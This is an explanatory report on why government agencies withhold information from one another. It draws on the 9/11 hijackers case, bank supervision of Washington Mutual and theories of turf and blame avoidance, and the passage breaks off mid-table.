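# Why government agencies withhold information from one another

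## What withholding is, and what the 9/11 Commission concluded

Much of the information that government agencies gather for their own work would also help other agencies. They often keep it to themselves, even when the law lets them share it and even in an emergency. Inquiries into the September 11 attacks of 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic all asked why. The question has come up again for the public bodies that test, regulate or investigate advanced AI systems, since each sees only part of what the developers do. In this report, the holder is the agency that has the information, the recipient is the agency that could use it, and the source is the person, firm or government from which the holder got it.

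### Hazmi and Mihdhar

Three official inquiries have reconstructed one American case in detail. In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem were planning a trip to Malaysia. Officials suspected, correctly, that they belonged to a terrorist cell. The NSA reported this to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), but it did not try to identify the men. According to *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter in the final report of the bipartisan 9/11 Commission, the NSA saw such research as a service to its customers and "waited to be asked". If anyone had asked, NSA analysts would have searched their database and promptly found that Nawaf was probably Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid. The State Department could then have matched the name to a US visa.

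By 5 January 2000 the CIA knew more. It had identified Khalid as Khalid al Mihdhar and had a photocopy of his passport, which contained a valid American visa. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Two September 11 Hijackers*, an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Ladin unit, given the pseudonym "Dwight", began drafting a message to tell the FBI about the visa at about 9:30 that morning. At around four in the afternoon a CIA desk officer, citing the unit's deputy chief, added the note "pls hold off on CIR for now" to the draft (a CIR is a report from the CIA to a particular agency). About three hours later the same officer sent a cable to CIA stations stating that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. In mid-January Dwight asked the deputy chief whether the message had been dropped or he should rewrite it, and the investigators could find no reply.

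On 15 January Hazmi and Mihdhar flew to Los Angeles. In March the CIA learned from a cable that Hazmi had made the trip, and again there is no evidence that anyone passed this on. The FBI learned about the two men's travel in late August 2001. It was still looking for Mihdhar on 11 September, when he and Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

Why the message never left the CIA is still unclear, because everyone involved told investigators that they remembered nothing about it. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) says the draft was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing. That does not quite fit with a note citing a superior's instruction, though the superior might have wanted edits. The CIA's inspector general could neither confirm nor rule out that the FBI got the visa information some other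 way, while the Justice Department's concluded that it did not. The Justice Department's conclusion has better support, because a CIA officer who briefed two FBI supervisors that week wrote down exactly what he had told them, in case the FBI later complained, and his e-mails do not mention a visa.

A single message might not have stopped the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought that watchlisting the two men would probably not have been enough by itself, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. It was more hopeful about finding them in the summer of 2001, when the authorities could have detained both and perhaps disrupted the plot. The agencies lost a chance to prevent the attacks, but nobody can now estimate how large it was.

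### The forms that withholding takes

Withholding here means any conduct by which an agency keeps useful information from another. The definition does not depend on motive, so it covers both the NSA's passivity and the CIA's hold on the draft. Dwight's message is an example of delay, because he was told only "for now" and not refused. The other forms all appear in the next twenty months of the same case, which the 9/11 Commission traced through the FBI's investigation of the October 2000 bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer.

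On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst, "Jane", met the New York agents on the *Cole* case and showed them surveillance photographs from Malaysia. They asked why the pictures had been taken and why the people in them were being followed. Jane had found NSA reports that partly answered these questions, but she didn't mention them because nobody could share their contents with criminal investigators without permission from an office in the Justice Department. The reports linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents already knew from their earlier work, and the link would have made them very interested in him. A common restriction of this kind is originator control, under which the recipient may not pass information on without the originator's consent. In this case, permission had to come from the Justice Department office instead of the NSA.

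In August, one of the *Cole* agents read an internal FBI notice about the search for Mihdhar and asked Jane for more information, which she refused to give. She told him that the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations kept him out of the search, and she thought he had to destroy his copy of the notice. She had misunderstood the rules. The NSA had approved passing its information to him, and he could have joined the search under the existing *Cole* case. Both of them worked for the FBI, so the habits that keep agencies from sharing information can also keep people within one agency from sharing it.

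Over-classification means giving information a more restrictive marking than its content calls for, so that people who could use it lack the clearance or the access to see it. Byman (2025), writing about American intelligence sharing with allies, describes "Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals" as a default marking that officials apply even when no highly sensitive source or method is at stake. Compartmentation is a related practice in which the holder shares information with only a short list of people. In January 2001, an informant who worked with both the CIA and the FBI recognised one of the *Cole* plotters in a photograph from the Malaysia meeting, which tied Mihdhar to the bombing. The CIA recorded this in internal operational reports that the FBI agent working with the same informant could not access. The agent also couldn't follow what the informant said, because he did not speak the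 informant's languages and his CIA colleague usually didn't translate. The two officers were friends, and the 9/11 Commission took the episode as proof that such gaps occur even where there is goodwill.

The remaining form of withholding is silence. A CIA analyst, "Dave", also attended the June meeting. He knew that Mihdhar had a visa, that Hazmi had gone to Los Angeles and that an informant had placed Mihdhar with the *Cole* plotter. No one asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane had assumed that he would speak up if he knew anything. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

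Silence is the hardest form of withholding to detect because it leaves so little evidence. Someone who is refused information knows that it exists and can appeal to someone senior, as the *Cole* agent did when he asked for a legal opinion. A delayed request remains open, and an auditor can read a condition or classification marking on a document. But someone who has never heard of the information has no reason to complain, and the agency holding it may not know that it has kept anything back. Even Dwight's message looked like silence from the FBI's side, since headquarters never knew that a draft existed. The Justice Department's investigators found it only in February 2004, when they noticed its title in a list of CIA documents that FBI employees had opened. They were looking only because of the attacks, and most silences of this kind probably never come to light. Any count of known cases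 will therefore overrepresent refusals.

All of this happened between federal agencies of roughly equal rank. Sharing between such agencies is called horizontal. Vertical sharing is between levels of government, for instance from Washington down to a city police force or from a county up to a federal agency. World Politics Review's *Information-Sharing and the Long Road to Intelligence Reform* notes that reformers after 2001 wanted to improve both.

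Both worked during one period before the attacks. In the last weeks of 1999, when arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border were all over the news, the FBI shared far more than usual, and local police and airport managers received kinds of intelligence they had not seen before. The 9/11 Commission attributed this to public alarm and to everyone knowing about the same concrete threat. So agencies can share when the pressure is high enough. The example is imperfect, though, because the alert ran into early January 2000, and Dwight's message stalled during it.

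### What the Commission thought had gone wrong

Section 13.3 of *How to Do It?*, the chapter of recommendations in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, bases its argument about information sharing on three patterns in the September 11 story. Sometimes information was available on request, but no one asked. Sometimes it went out in a compartmented channel. Sometimes a person asked for it, but the holder could not share it.

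The Commission saw a single rule, need to know, behind all three. Under this rule, an official releases information only to someone who shows in advance that his work requires it. The rule depends on the assumptions that officials can tell beforehand who will need a fact, and that the danger of a leak outweighs the benefit of wider circulation. The Hazmi case is a nearly perfect counterexample to the first assumption. The FBI agents who would have wanted his name could not demonstrate a need for it because they did not know there was a name to ask for. Both assumptions made more sense in the Cold War, when each agency tracked its own sort of Soviet target, sent out finished reports and had years to adjust. The Commission accepted that spies remained a real concern, but thought the balance had shifted toward sharing.

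The 9/11 Commission also found that incentives discourage sharing. An official who shares information risks criminal, civil or administrative sanctions and can expect little reward. Officials don't bear the consequences of over-classifying information, and they aren't penalized for failing to share it.

An officer who has a report that might help another agency takes a personal risk by sending it. If it leaks, he may lose his job or worse, and if it helps, the other agency makes the arrest. If he keeps it, usually nothing happens to him, even if the report was vital, because hardly anyone knows he had it. Keeping it is therefore safer for him, however likely it is to help. The government as a whole may be much worse off, but the officer does not bear that loss.

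This explanation of the actual case is only partly convincing. It fits Jane well, because she faced a rule backed by a court and read it cautiously. It fits the unsent message less well, because no witness described being afraid to send it. The section also gives no count of officials who suffered for sharing information, so the reader can't check how large the risk was.

The Commission wanted to replace "need to know" with a culture of "need to share", in which agencies by default make information available to others who may need it. In the report's notes, it credits this idea to testimony that James Steinberg, a former deputy national security adviser, gave in October 2003. The Commission also makes a moral argument that agencies behave as if they own the information they collect, when taxpayers have paid for it and the agencies owe it to them to use it.

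### The remedies

The Commission's first remedy is for information procedures to reward sharing, to restore a better balance between security and shared knowledge. Although its diagnosis emphasizes incentives, section 13.3 names no reward or penalty. The nearest thing to a model appears earlier in the same chapter, where the Commission praises a 1986 law that required military officers to serve outside their own branch to win promotion.

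The 9/11 Commission's second remedy was to reverse the order of intelligence reports. American reports at the time put the sensitive material at the top and the portion that recipients could pass on below a "tear line". Under the proposal, a report's author would separate the facts from the sources and methods behind them while writing, and would open with the facts in their most shareable form. Readers who needed more detail could request it, and the system would grant or deny each request under set rules and keep an audit trail of who had viewed what.

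Third, agencies would keep their own databases but make them searchable across agency lines, with controls on each piece of data and not just on entry to the network. The Commission took this design from a task force of the Markle Foundation, a private charity, which called it a trusted information network. It asked the president to lead the work, on the grounds that the technology already existed and the hard questions were legal ones. Officials needed guidelines telling them plainly what they could and could not do. (Jane could have used some.)

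A search that reached into CIA files would probably have helped in the summer of 2001. Jane searched a shared intelligence database before the June meeting, but Mihdhar's visa did not come up because the CIA had not distributed its reports on him. The wider search might well have found it.

The January 2000 case is a harder test. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that about 50 to 60 people, including FBI officers on loan, read at least one cable about the two men's travel in the first three months of that year. Several of them had access to the information more than once over eighteen months, but no one made sure that FBI headquarters knew. One of the FBI officers told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that there was too much cable traffic for one person to read.

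The Commission partly concedes this point elsewhere in the chapter, where it says that talk of "information sharing" describes the symptoms. The underlying problem, in its view, was that no one was in charge of the case. It therefore made two larger proposals, a National Counterterrorism Center to plan joint operations and a National Intelligence Director over all the agencies. Congress enacted both in some form later that year.

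Wider sharing also has drawbacks. By 2004, according to the chapter, officials were passing nearly every reported threat, however dubious, as far up as the president. The MacArthur Foundation's *Why Intelligence Sharing Can't Always Make Us Safer* adds that when agencies first pool everything among themselves to write one complete assessment, the pooling can become a kind of hoarding, because the people who must act are left waiting.

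### Other explanations

One of five competing explanations for withholding is that officials fear punishment. The Commission's point about sanctions and missing rewards is a specific version of this explanation. Two decades later, Byman still lists harsh penalties for individual officers among the obstacles to sharing with allies.

A second explanation is turf, the tasks and decisions that an agency regards as its own and defends against rivals. On this view, information helps the agency stay in charge of them. Sales (2010), in *Share and Share Alike*, asks what intelligence agencies try to maximise and treats sharing as a problem of intellectual property.

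The third explanation is more favorable to the agencies that withhold information. Informants, banks and foreign governments provide information because they expect confidentiality, and they may stop if an agency passes it around.

An agency may also withhold information because it doesn't trust the recipient to understand it or keep it safe. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Bridget Nolan argued in her study of intelligence analysts that the way an agency shapes its own people almost inevitably hinders cooperation with others. An FBI supervisor who joined the CIA's Bin Ladin unit in 1999 recalled walking "into a buzz saw" of hostility.

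A fifth view is that the main obstacle is practical rather than a matter of motive, because agencies often lack the staff, systems or clear procedures to share what they would willingly give away. The inspectors general lean this way. The CIA's inspector general blamed the watchlisting failure on workload, unclear duties and bad management. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) lists among the impediments how the agencies used staff on loan, poor procedures for recording what the CIA had sent, and inadequate facilities in FBI field offices.

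We cannot tell from one intelligence case which of these matters most, and the two later crises involved very different agencies. In 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was the main federal supervisor of savings banks, including Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits at these banks and handled the ones that failed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the securities markets and supervised the big independent investment banks, including Lehman Brothers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised large bank holding companies in its district and, from March 2008, also lent directly to investment banks.

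During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled national figures and issued guidance, but it depended on the states for most of its data. Local health departments received case reports from doctors and laboratories, traced contacts and sent their numbers upward, so much of the sharing that mattered in 2020 was between levels of government.

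## The view that agencies withhold to protect their turf

The turf view holds that an agency keeps information from a rival because withholding serves the agency better than sharing does, even if this harms the rest of the government. An agency may therefore withhold information even when nobody in it is frightened, careless or short of equipment.

### What agencies want

The economist Anthony Downs set out a general version of the idea in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He treated a government bureau's responsibilities as a territory, with a core where the bureau alone makes policy and borderlands where other bureaus also have a say. Bureaus fight mostly over the borderlands, because nobody can draw the boundaries exactly and new problems keep moving them.

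The political scientist James Q. Wilson put more weight on autonomy, an agency's ability to pursue its priorities without outside interference. As Sales summarises Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989), an agency with a lot of autonomy has few or no rivals for its work, few political constraints from above, and a widely shared idea of its central tasks. Wilson had written earlier that officials value a monopoly on a small piece of turf more than a competitive position on a large one.

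Turf in this sense has little to do with size, and agencies sometimes turn it down. The Army Corps of Engineers declined for years to protect wetlands, though Congress had signalled fairly clearly that it should, because the work would have taken resources away from navigable waterways. The FBI long resisted drug investigations because it preferred solving kidnappings and feared that an intractable problem would spoil its reputation. Sales uses these cases against the economist William Niskanen, who held that bureaus try to maximise their discretionary budgets. Agencies gladly take money for what they already want to do but may refuse it if it comes with unwelcome duties.

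Sales proposes that intelligence agencies maximise influence and autonomy rather than budgets. By influence he means the ability to shape the decisions of the senior officials who read an agency's reports, and to keep rivals from doing so.

An agency can lose influence by sharing information because the recipient may get the credit. The President's Daily Brief, a digest of intelligence that the president receives each morning, has limited space, and analysts consider it a triumph to get an item in. If the FBI passes a fact to the CIA and the CIA builds a striking report around it, the CIA gets the slot, and the FBI has paid to collect information that helped a competitor.

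Sharing information can also threaten an agency's autonomy, even when credit is hardly at stake. Sales imagines a Russian spy inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The CIA would want to turn him into a double agent and feed Moscow false information through him, which requires secrecy. The FBI would want to arrest and prosecute him, which would make the case public. Because these plans are incompatible, whichever agency finds him first has a reason not to tell the other, which would demand a say in the case and might take it over.

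Sales compares an agency holding information to a firm with a trade secret, which is valuable only while competitors lack it. The comparison helps explain originator control. A restaurant can license its recipe to one partner who promises not to pass it on, and the recipe keeps most of its value. Similarly, an agency that gives a report to one recipient under originator control loses its advantage over that recipient but keeps it over everyone else.

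### The exchange rule

Suppose the CIA and the FBI consider swapping what each knows about a terrorist group. According to Sales, a rational CIA would trade only if it gained more from the swap than the FBI did, because the president listens less to the CIA when he listens more to the FBI. A private firm in the CIA's place would trade whenever the swap left it better off, even if its partner gained more.

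Suppose, using invented numbers, that a swap of information would improve the quality of the CIA's reports by 4 units and the FBI's by 6. The government as a whole would be better informed by 10 units, but the CIA would slip by 2 relative to the FBI, so it would refuse.

Changing the numbers doesn't help. If the CIA gains 6 and the FBI 4, the CIA wants to trade and the FBI refuses. The CIA needs B to be greater than C and the FBI needs C to be greater than B, so no pair of numbers satisfies both. When the gains are equal, neither agency moves ahead, and even slight effort or expense in making the exchange is enough to stop it. So two agencies that know the values and both apply the rule never trade.

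Sales himself attributes the difficulty to ignorance. The CIA can't estimate B because it doesn't know what the FBI has, and it can't estimate C because it doesn't know what the FBI could do with the CIA's files. It declines to swap because it fears that C is larger than B. This is psychologically plausible, but if the rule is right, better knowledge would make swaps less likely. Two agencies can agree to a swap only if at least one of them misjudges it, for instance because each believes that it is getting the better deal. Even then, a careful agency would take the other's eagerness as a sign that the other was getting the better deal.

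Real agencies do trade information, so the strict rule can't be the whole story. Sales calls influence zero-sum "or nearly so", and the qualification matters a good deal. Suppose that an agency subtracts only a fraction k of its rival's gain from its own, so that its net gain is its own gain minus k times the rival's. At k = 0 it behaves like a firm, and at k = 1 it follows Sales's rule. With the same invented gains of 4 and 6:

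| k | CIA's net gain | FBI's net gain | Do they trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 2.8 | No, the CIA refuses |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | No, the CIA refuses |

The agencies make the swap when k is below the smaller gain divided by the larger, which is two-thirds here. Mild rivalry therefore blocks only trades in which one agency gains much more than the other. Sales expects agencies to worry most about free riding when the recipient competes with them directly, as the FBI and the NSA do over intercepted communications. In these terms, k is higher between agencies that compete more closely.

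An agency is less willing to give information away than to trade it, because if it receives nothing back, its net gain is negative for any k above zero. Many important cases are like this. The CIA would have got nothing from the FBI in return for telling it about Mihdhar's visa, at least not that week.

At k = 0.8, the side that gains more could compensate the other. If the FBI gave the CIA something worth 1 to both of them, each agency's own gain would be 5, and after subtracting 0.8 times the other's 5, each would end up 1 ahead. At k = 1, the net gains add up to zero, so no transfer between the two can leave both better off. Even money from outside would help only if the agencies valued it for itself and not as a lead over each other.

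Choosing a reward for sharing is also difficult, and Sales finds problems with most of the options. A share of the recipient's later budget would be hard to calculate, because budgets reflect years of successes and failures, along with congressional politics. Agencies already credit one another in footnotes and still hoard information, so a footnote is evidently too small a reward. Joint authorship is a bigger reward, but not if ten agencies have to share it. Sales finally considers a market in which agencies would buy and sell information for cash, though he offers it as a thought experiment and doesn't endorse it.

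A common superior changes the problem more than a payment does. The president has no reason to care which agency gains more. He sees a total of 10 and would order the swap. He could also reward the agencies for what they achieve together, which would lower k. Both options are hard to carry out because he doesn't know what each agency has in its files, so he can't easily tell when one disobeys. He also helps create the contest because, as Sales observes, he is both the agencies' boss and their customer, and he decides every morning whose work to read.

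Laurence Tai has modelled information sharing between agencies that compete for resources instead of a president's attention. If the total budget is fixed, the arithmetic above still applies, because any increase in one agency's share reduces another's. If the budget grows when the agencies succeed together, the rivalry weakens and some exchanges of information become worthwhile again. The incentive to share therefore depends a good deal on whether those who control the budget reward agencies separately or jointly.

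*The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy* (Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu, 2013) describes a laboratory test of that difference. Two players each received part of a small database, in which every entry gave a person's nationality, his language and whether he was a target. Passing an entry to the other player cost a dollar, and players could pass false entries. In theory, if the game is played once and only the first player to reconstruct the whole database wins a bonus, neither should share anything. If one player's success earns a bonus for both, they should share as much as is efficient.

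The participants played four sets of 16 rounds, and the results supported the common finding that competition harms performance. But they did not fully fit the theory. Berg and colleagues report behaviour that self-interest alone could not explain, and players shared more when each had less information to begin with. The experiment makes it credible that a reward scheme can lead people to withhold information even when they have no agency to defend. No laboratory experiment can show whether the CIA and the FBI are really in a winner-takes-all contest.

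### How far the intelligence cases support the theory

Sales calls his evidence that agencies seek influence and autonomy "anecdotal," and he calls his conclusions "tentative" because much of the record is presumably still classified. He knew the subject firsthand, having worked on information sharing at the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. But a handful of cases he selected can't show how often agencies withhold information to protect their turf, and in several of them another reason would explain the withholding equally well.

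The clearest example is from 1942. One night in October, officers of the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor, broke into the Spanish embassy in Washington to copy a cipher tape. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, found out and sent agents to arrest them. The agents arrived with lights and sirens on. This seems clearly to have been a turf war. It shows what a rival might do with information, rather than an agency withholding it, but that also shows why the Office might have preferred not to tell Hoover what it was doing.

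Before 2001 the NSA stopped giving FBI investigators and New York prosecutors its intercepts of Osama bin Laden's satellite phone calls. They responded with a plan to collect the calls themselves, using antennas on Palau and Diego Garcia, and built a telephone booth in Kandahar for militants who wanted to call home. The NSA gave in and handed over the intercepts. Sales suggests that the NSA may have been protecting its dominance in foreign intercepts. Its surrender fits that explanation, because a monopoly has little value once the FBI is about to break it. But the NSA's apparent reason at the time was to protect its sources and methods, and an agency worried about those might also prefer a controlled handover to a second, clumsier effort to intercept the same phone.

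The evidence is similarly uncertain for the Department of Homeland Security. In 2008 President Bush ordered common rules for sharing sensitive but unclassified information, but exempted four categories that the department controlled, including data on weaknesses at chemical plants. Sales thinks the department most likely lobbied for the exemptions so that it would remain the only agency able to write reports on the subject, but he gives no direct evidence of the lobbying. He also points out that companies mostly provide such data voluntarily and might stop if it spread, which is a reason for confidentiality unrelated to rivalry between agencies.

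Sales is more speculative still about Hazmi and Mihdhar. He writes that maybe the CIA feared that the FBI would take over the case, that prosecutions would annoy the Saudis who had supplied the tip, or that arrests would ruin an attempt to recruit the two men. He does report one detail that points to turf. When the FBI agent on loan asked to pass on the news, his hosts told him it was "not a matter for the FBI". Sales takes the line from Lawrence Wright's book *The Looming Tower*, and it is hard to reconcile with the official inquiries, whose witnesses said they remembered nothing about the message.

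Sales's most convincing examples of autonomy, the embassy break-in and the imagined spy, also don't fit his stated scope. Both are operations, but he says he is explaining why agencies withhold strategic intelligence, about the capabilities and intentions of hostile powers, and leaving aside information about operations in progress. Agencies probably do guard their operations jealously, but it is less clear that they guard a general assessment of, say, Algerian militants for the same reason.

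### Washington Mutual

Bank supervision offers a better-documented test, because the two agencies argued in letters and e-mails that investigators later read. Sales doesn't discuss bank supervisors, so this extends his theory. Washington Mutual had about $307 billion in assets when it failed and was the largest institution that the OTS supervised, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). The OTS got most of its funding from fees on the savings banks it regulated, and Washington Mutual paid between 12 and 15 percent of those fees from 2003 to 2008. The fees totaled $267.3 million in 2008, so the bank paid roughly $32 million to $40 million that year.

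The FDIC, which insured Washington Mutual's deposits, estimated in 2008 that liquidating the bank would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the deposit insurance fund. The FDIC wanted access to the bank's files, but the agency that controlled access stood to lose a large customer if the bank was liquidated.

The FDIC and the OTS got along until 2005. The FDIC was the main federal supervisor of a smaller bank in the same group, and the OTS routinely used FDIC examiners to help with its own examinations. In January 2005, the smaller bank merged into Washington Mutual and the FDIC lost its supervisory role. After that, it could keep one examiner assigned to Washington Mutual, but to bring in others it had to invoke its back-up authority, the legal power to examine a bank that another agency supervises.

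An interagency memorandum of understanding, dated 29 January 2002, set the terms for such requests. The FDIC had to apply in writing and show either that the bank posed a "heightened risk" to the insurance fund or that its condition was deteriorating and might soon put it in trouble. The supervisor decided whether the FDIC had shown enough. Even if the supervisor approved the request, the FDIC got no direct access to the bank's data, and it had to rely as far as possible on the supervisor's work to spare the bank a second set of examiners.

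The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General pointed out that this requirement was circular, because the FDIC had to demonstrate a high risk before it could see the information it needed to assess that risk. The 9/11 Commission had found the same defect in the need-to-know principle.

The two official descriptions of the agreement define heightened risk differently. In the joint evaluation, a bank is at heightened risk if supervisors rate it 3 or worse on a scale from 1 (sound) to 5 (extremely unsafe), or if it has too little capital. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee as the FDIC's inspector general, Rymer (2010) said in *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* that a bank had to meet both conditions. Washington Mutual met the looser test in February 2008 but never met the stricter one, because it counted as well capitalised until the day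 it closed.

The FDIC asked for access every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2005 the OTS agreed but would not let the FDIC look at Long Beach Mortgage's subprime lending, on the grounds that Washington Mutual's parent owned the company, not the bank itself.

On 1 September 2006 the OTS refused outright. Its regional director wrote that he knew of no disagreement between the FDIC and the OTS over the bank, that the OTS would examine the areas in question anyway, and that it would share its findings. Internal OTS e-mails show that officials thought the agreement required a rating of 3, and the bank had a 2. The FDIC's regional director replied that access did not require a disagreement and that the bank's size was reason enough. The dispute went to Washington, and on 10 November the OTS reversed itself but imposed restrictions. The FDIC's assigned examiner could work at the bank only while the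 OTS team was there. He had to send every request for information through the OTS examiner in charge, and the OTS did not want FDIC staff to "actively participate in our examination activities and conclusions".

In 2007 the OTS approved the FDIC's request but withheld the residential loan files. The FDIC wanted them because it had doubts about how the bank decided whom to lend to, and suspected that OTS examiners hadn't read enough of the files to understand the risk. The OTS considered reading loan files to be examination, which was its job, rather than insurance assessment, which was the FDIC's. Careless lending was one of the main reasons the bank failed. In 2008 the FDIC asked to send nine examiners, and the OTS agreed but complained about the number.

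By then the two agencies were also disputing the bank's rating. The OTS had kept it at 2 from 2001 to 2007 and lowered it to 3 in February 2008, after losses appeared. In May FDIC officials objected to leaving it at 3. Their model indicated that the bank needed another $5 billion in capital, and they wanted the OTS to demand it. The OTS thought the model rested on faulty assumptions and that a recent $2 billion from the bank's parent company was enough. The agencies compromised by requiring a plan for raising capital, without specifying an amount, as part of an informal enforcement agreement with the bank.

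On 11 August the FDIC argued for a rating of 4 in a memorandum to the OTS. On 8 September it took the matter to OTS headquarters, where the chief operating officer answered that the regional offices should finish their discussion first. On 10 September the FDIC bypassed the OTS and told Washington Mutual's new chief executive that it intended to rate the bank a 4. Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September, and depositors withdrew $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual in the next eight days. The OTS lowered its rating to 4 on 18 September. On 25 September the OTS closed the bank, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase at no loss to the insurance fund.

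### Was it turf?

The OTS had a respectable answer to the charge, and it could have issued the refusal of 1 September without any concern for turf. It was applying an agreement that the FDIC's own board had approved and that was meant to protect banks from duplicate examinations. The bank was rated 2, and in 2006 the FDIC conceded that it did not dispute the OTS's findings. The OTS also offered to share its conclusions.

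But he would have had to read the agreement narrowly. It allowed the FDIC to examine a bank because of deteriorating conditions or adverse developments, as well as heightened risk. The OTS e-mails treated all of these as requiring a rating of 3, so the FDIC could not examine the bank until the OTS itself had downgraded it. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General reported in 2010 that OTS policy called for joint examinations with the FDIC unless there were compelling reasons against them, and for the broader scope when the two agencies disagreed. They found that the OTS had not always followed this policy at Washington Mutual.

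The OTS's denial of the loan files is better evidence of turf protection than its refusal in 2006. By 2007 it had accepted the FDIC's presence, so the threshold was no longer the issue. It objected to the kind of work the FDIC wanted to do. An agency worried about its autonomy would do as the OTS did and share its conclusions but withhold the raw material. The OTS's findings reflected its own judgment, whereas the loan files would have let the FDIC form a separate judgment and compare the two. According to the inspectors general, the OTS took the FDIC's attempts to review information as an affront to its examiners' abilities.

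The fees gave the OTS a motive to keep the bank content, and a supervisor in that position might not welcome a second agency looking for reasons to lower the rating. But the fees did not depend on who read the loan files, and the inspectors general blamed the friction on the agreement and on the tension between the roles of supervisor and insurer. The timing is also inconclusive, because the bank was just as important to the OTS's income in 2003 and 2004, when FDIC examiners were regularly helping out. The FDIC's position, however, had changed. It used to have a bank of its own in the group, but after 2005 it was an outsider with nothing to offer in return. That fits the idea that agencies share information when they can expect something back, though the OTS did grant most of the 2005 request and became difficult only the following year.

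The case supports the part of Sales's theory about autonomy much better than the part about influence. The exchange rule requires an audience with limited attention, such as a president with one briefing to read, and the OTS and the FDIC had no such reader to compete for. They disagreed about what to do with the bank, rather like the two agencies in the story of the Russian spy. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, said in August 2008 that the supervisor wanted to restore the bank to health while the insurer wanted to deal with it early, before it lost more value. The argument over the rating and the $5 billion was a disagreement of this kind and hardly a case of withholding, since both agencies knew by the summer of 2008 that the bank was in serious trouble.

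The FDIC's board also had the legal power to order a special examination of any insured bank whenever it thought one necessary to determine the bank's condition for insurance purposes, as Rymer told the senators. The board had itself accepted the restraint in the 2002 agreement. The FDIC could also have taken enforcement action, but it would normally have had to recommend action to the OTS, wait up to 60 days and then petition the FDIC board, where the director of the OTS had a seat. FDIC officials briefly considered this in 2008 and decided that persuasion would be easier.

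The missing information may also have made little difference. The FDIC kept its own confidential risk grade for the bank, from A (low risk) to E (serious concern), and lowered it from B to between B and C in mid-2004, to C in 2007 and to E by mid-2008. Its quarterly report in mid-2005 described the risky loans and poor underwriting that later caused the bank to fail. Yet the FDIC did not challenge the OTS's rating until 2008, because it thought the rating was right. The borrowers were still paying, and FDIC examiners said nobody could have predicted how far house prices would fall. The FDIC also could not have charged the bank much more for insurance, since the regulations tied premiums to the supervisor's rating and the bank's capital. From 2003 to 2006, it was not allowed to charge a bank in the best category anything.

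This doesn't quite clear the OTS. The FDIC reached its benign view without the loan files, which might have changed its mind, but the OTS had them all along. OTS examiners spent more than 31,000 hours on the examination that began in January 2007 alone, and they issued 545 findings about the bank between 2003 and 2008, many of them repeats. They told investigators that it would have been difficult to lower the bank's loan-quality rating while the bank was making money.

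## The view that officials withhold because they fear punishment

Sharing information may be good for an agency or the country but bad for the official who shares it. On this view, officials withhold information to protect themselves because, as the 9/11 Commission described, they risk sanctions for sharing it and lack rewards for doing so.

### Blame and credit

Sales compares an analyst who goes along with his colleagues' opinion with one who offers an unusual opinion. If the whole group is wrong, so many people share the blame that nobody suffers much. Sales knew of no CIA analyst who was disciplined for sharing the mistaken consensus that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If the lone analyst is wrong, his superiors know exactly whom to transfer or demote. If he is right, they have little to give him, because government pay mostly follows seniority. The *Cole* agent whom Jane shut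 out of the search for Mihdhar wrote in an angry e-mail that someday somebody would die. His prediction came true within weeks, and Sales found no sign that anyone rewarded him.

The imbalance is worse when an official shares information. Even if the recipient achieves a breakthrough, the official's own superiors may resent him for helping a rival agency. Fear and turf overlap here, since a boss who punishes him may be defending turf. He also risks blame for a leak and a criminal charge. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who passes on a company's confidential data without legal authority faces up to a year in prison, and the law doesn't clearly define that authority. Some intelligence officials buy insurance against legal costs. Sales expects a sensible official to stop well short of what he thinks the law allows.

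Political scientists have found similar behaviour across government. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials arrange their work to avoid blame, such as by following protocols, doing what their peers do or not acting at all. Sales makes the slightly different claim that officials really do have more to lose than to gain, rather than that they dread a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. He infers this from pay scales and disciplinary powers and has no figures on actual careers.

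An investigator can also identify an official who disclosed information more easily than one who withheld it. A leak inquiry can start from the disclosure's sender, date and recipient, but a failure to share information has no specific date and usually involves many people. Each of the 50 to 60 people who read the CIA's cables about Hazmi and Mihdhar could reasonably suppose that telling the FBI was someone else's job.

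### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an official holds 100 reports that might help another agency, under rules nobody has clearly explained to him. If he shares them all, 10 help prevent harm, and each of those brings the public 100 units of benefit. One leaks and does the public 300 units of harm. In four other cases, a lawyer later decides he broke a rule, although nobody was harmed. The net benefit to the public is 700 units, or 7 per report.

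The official does less well. Each success earns him thanks worth 5, which makes 50. The leak and the four breaches cost him 40 each in reprimands and lost promotions, which makes 200. He ends up 150 behind, or 1.5 per report. If he keeps the reports, nothing happens to him, so he keeps them. Four changes could reverse his choice:

| Change | His gain per report from sharing instead of keeping | His choice |
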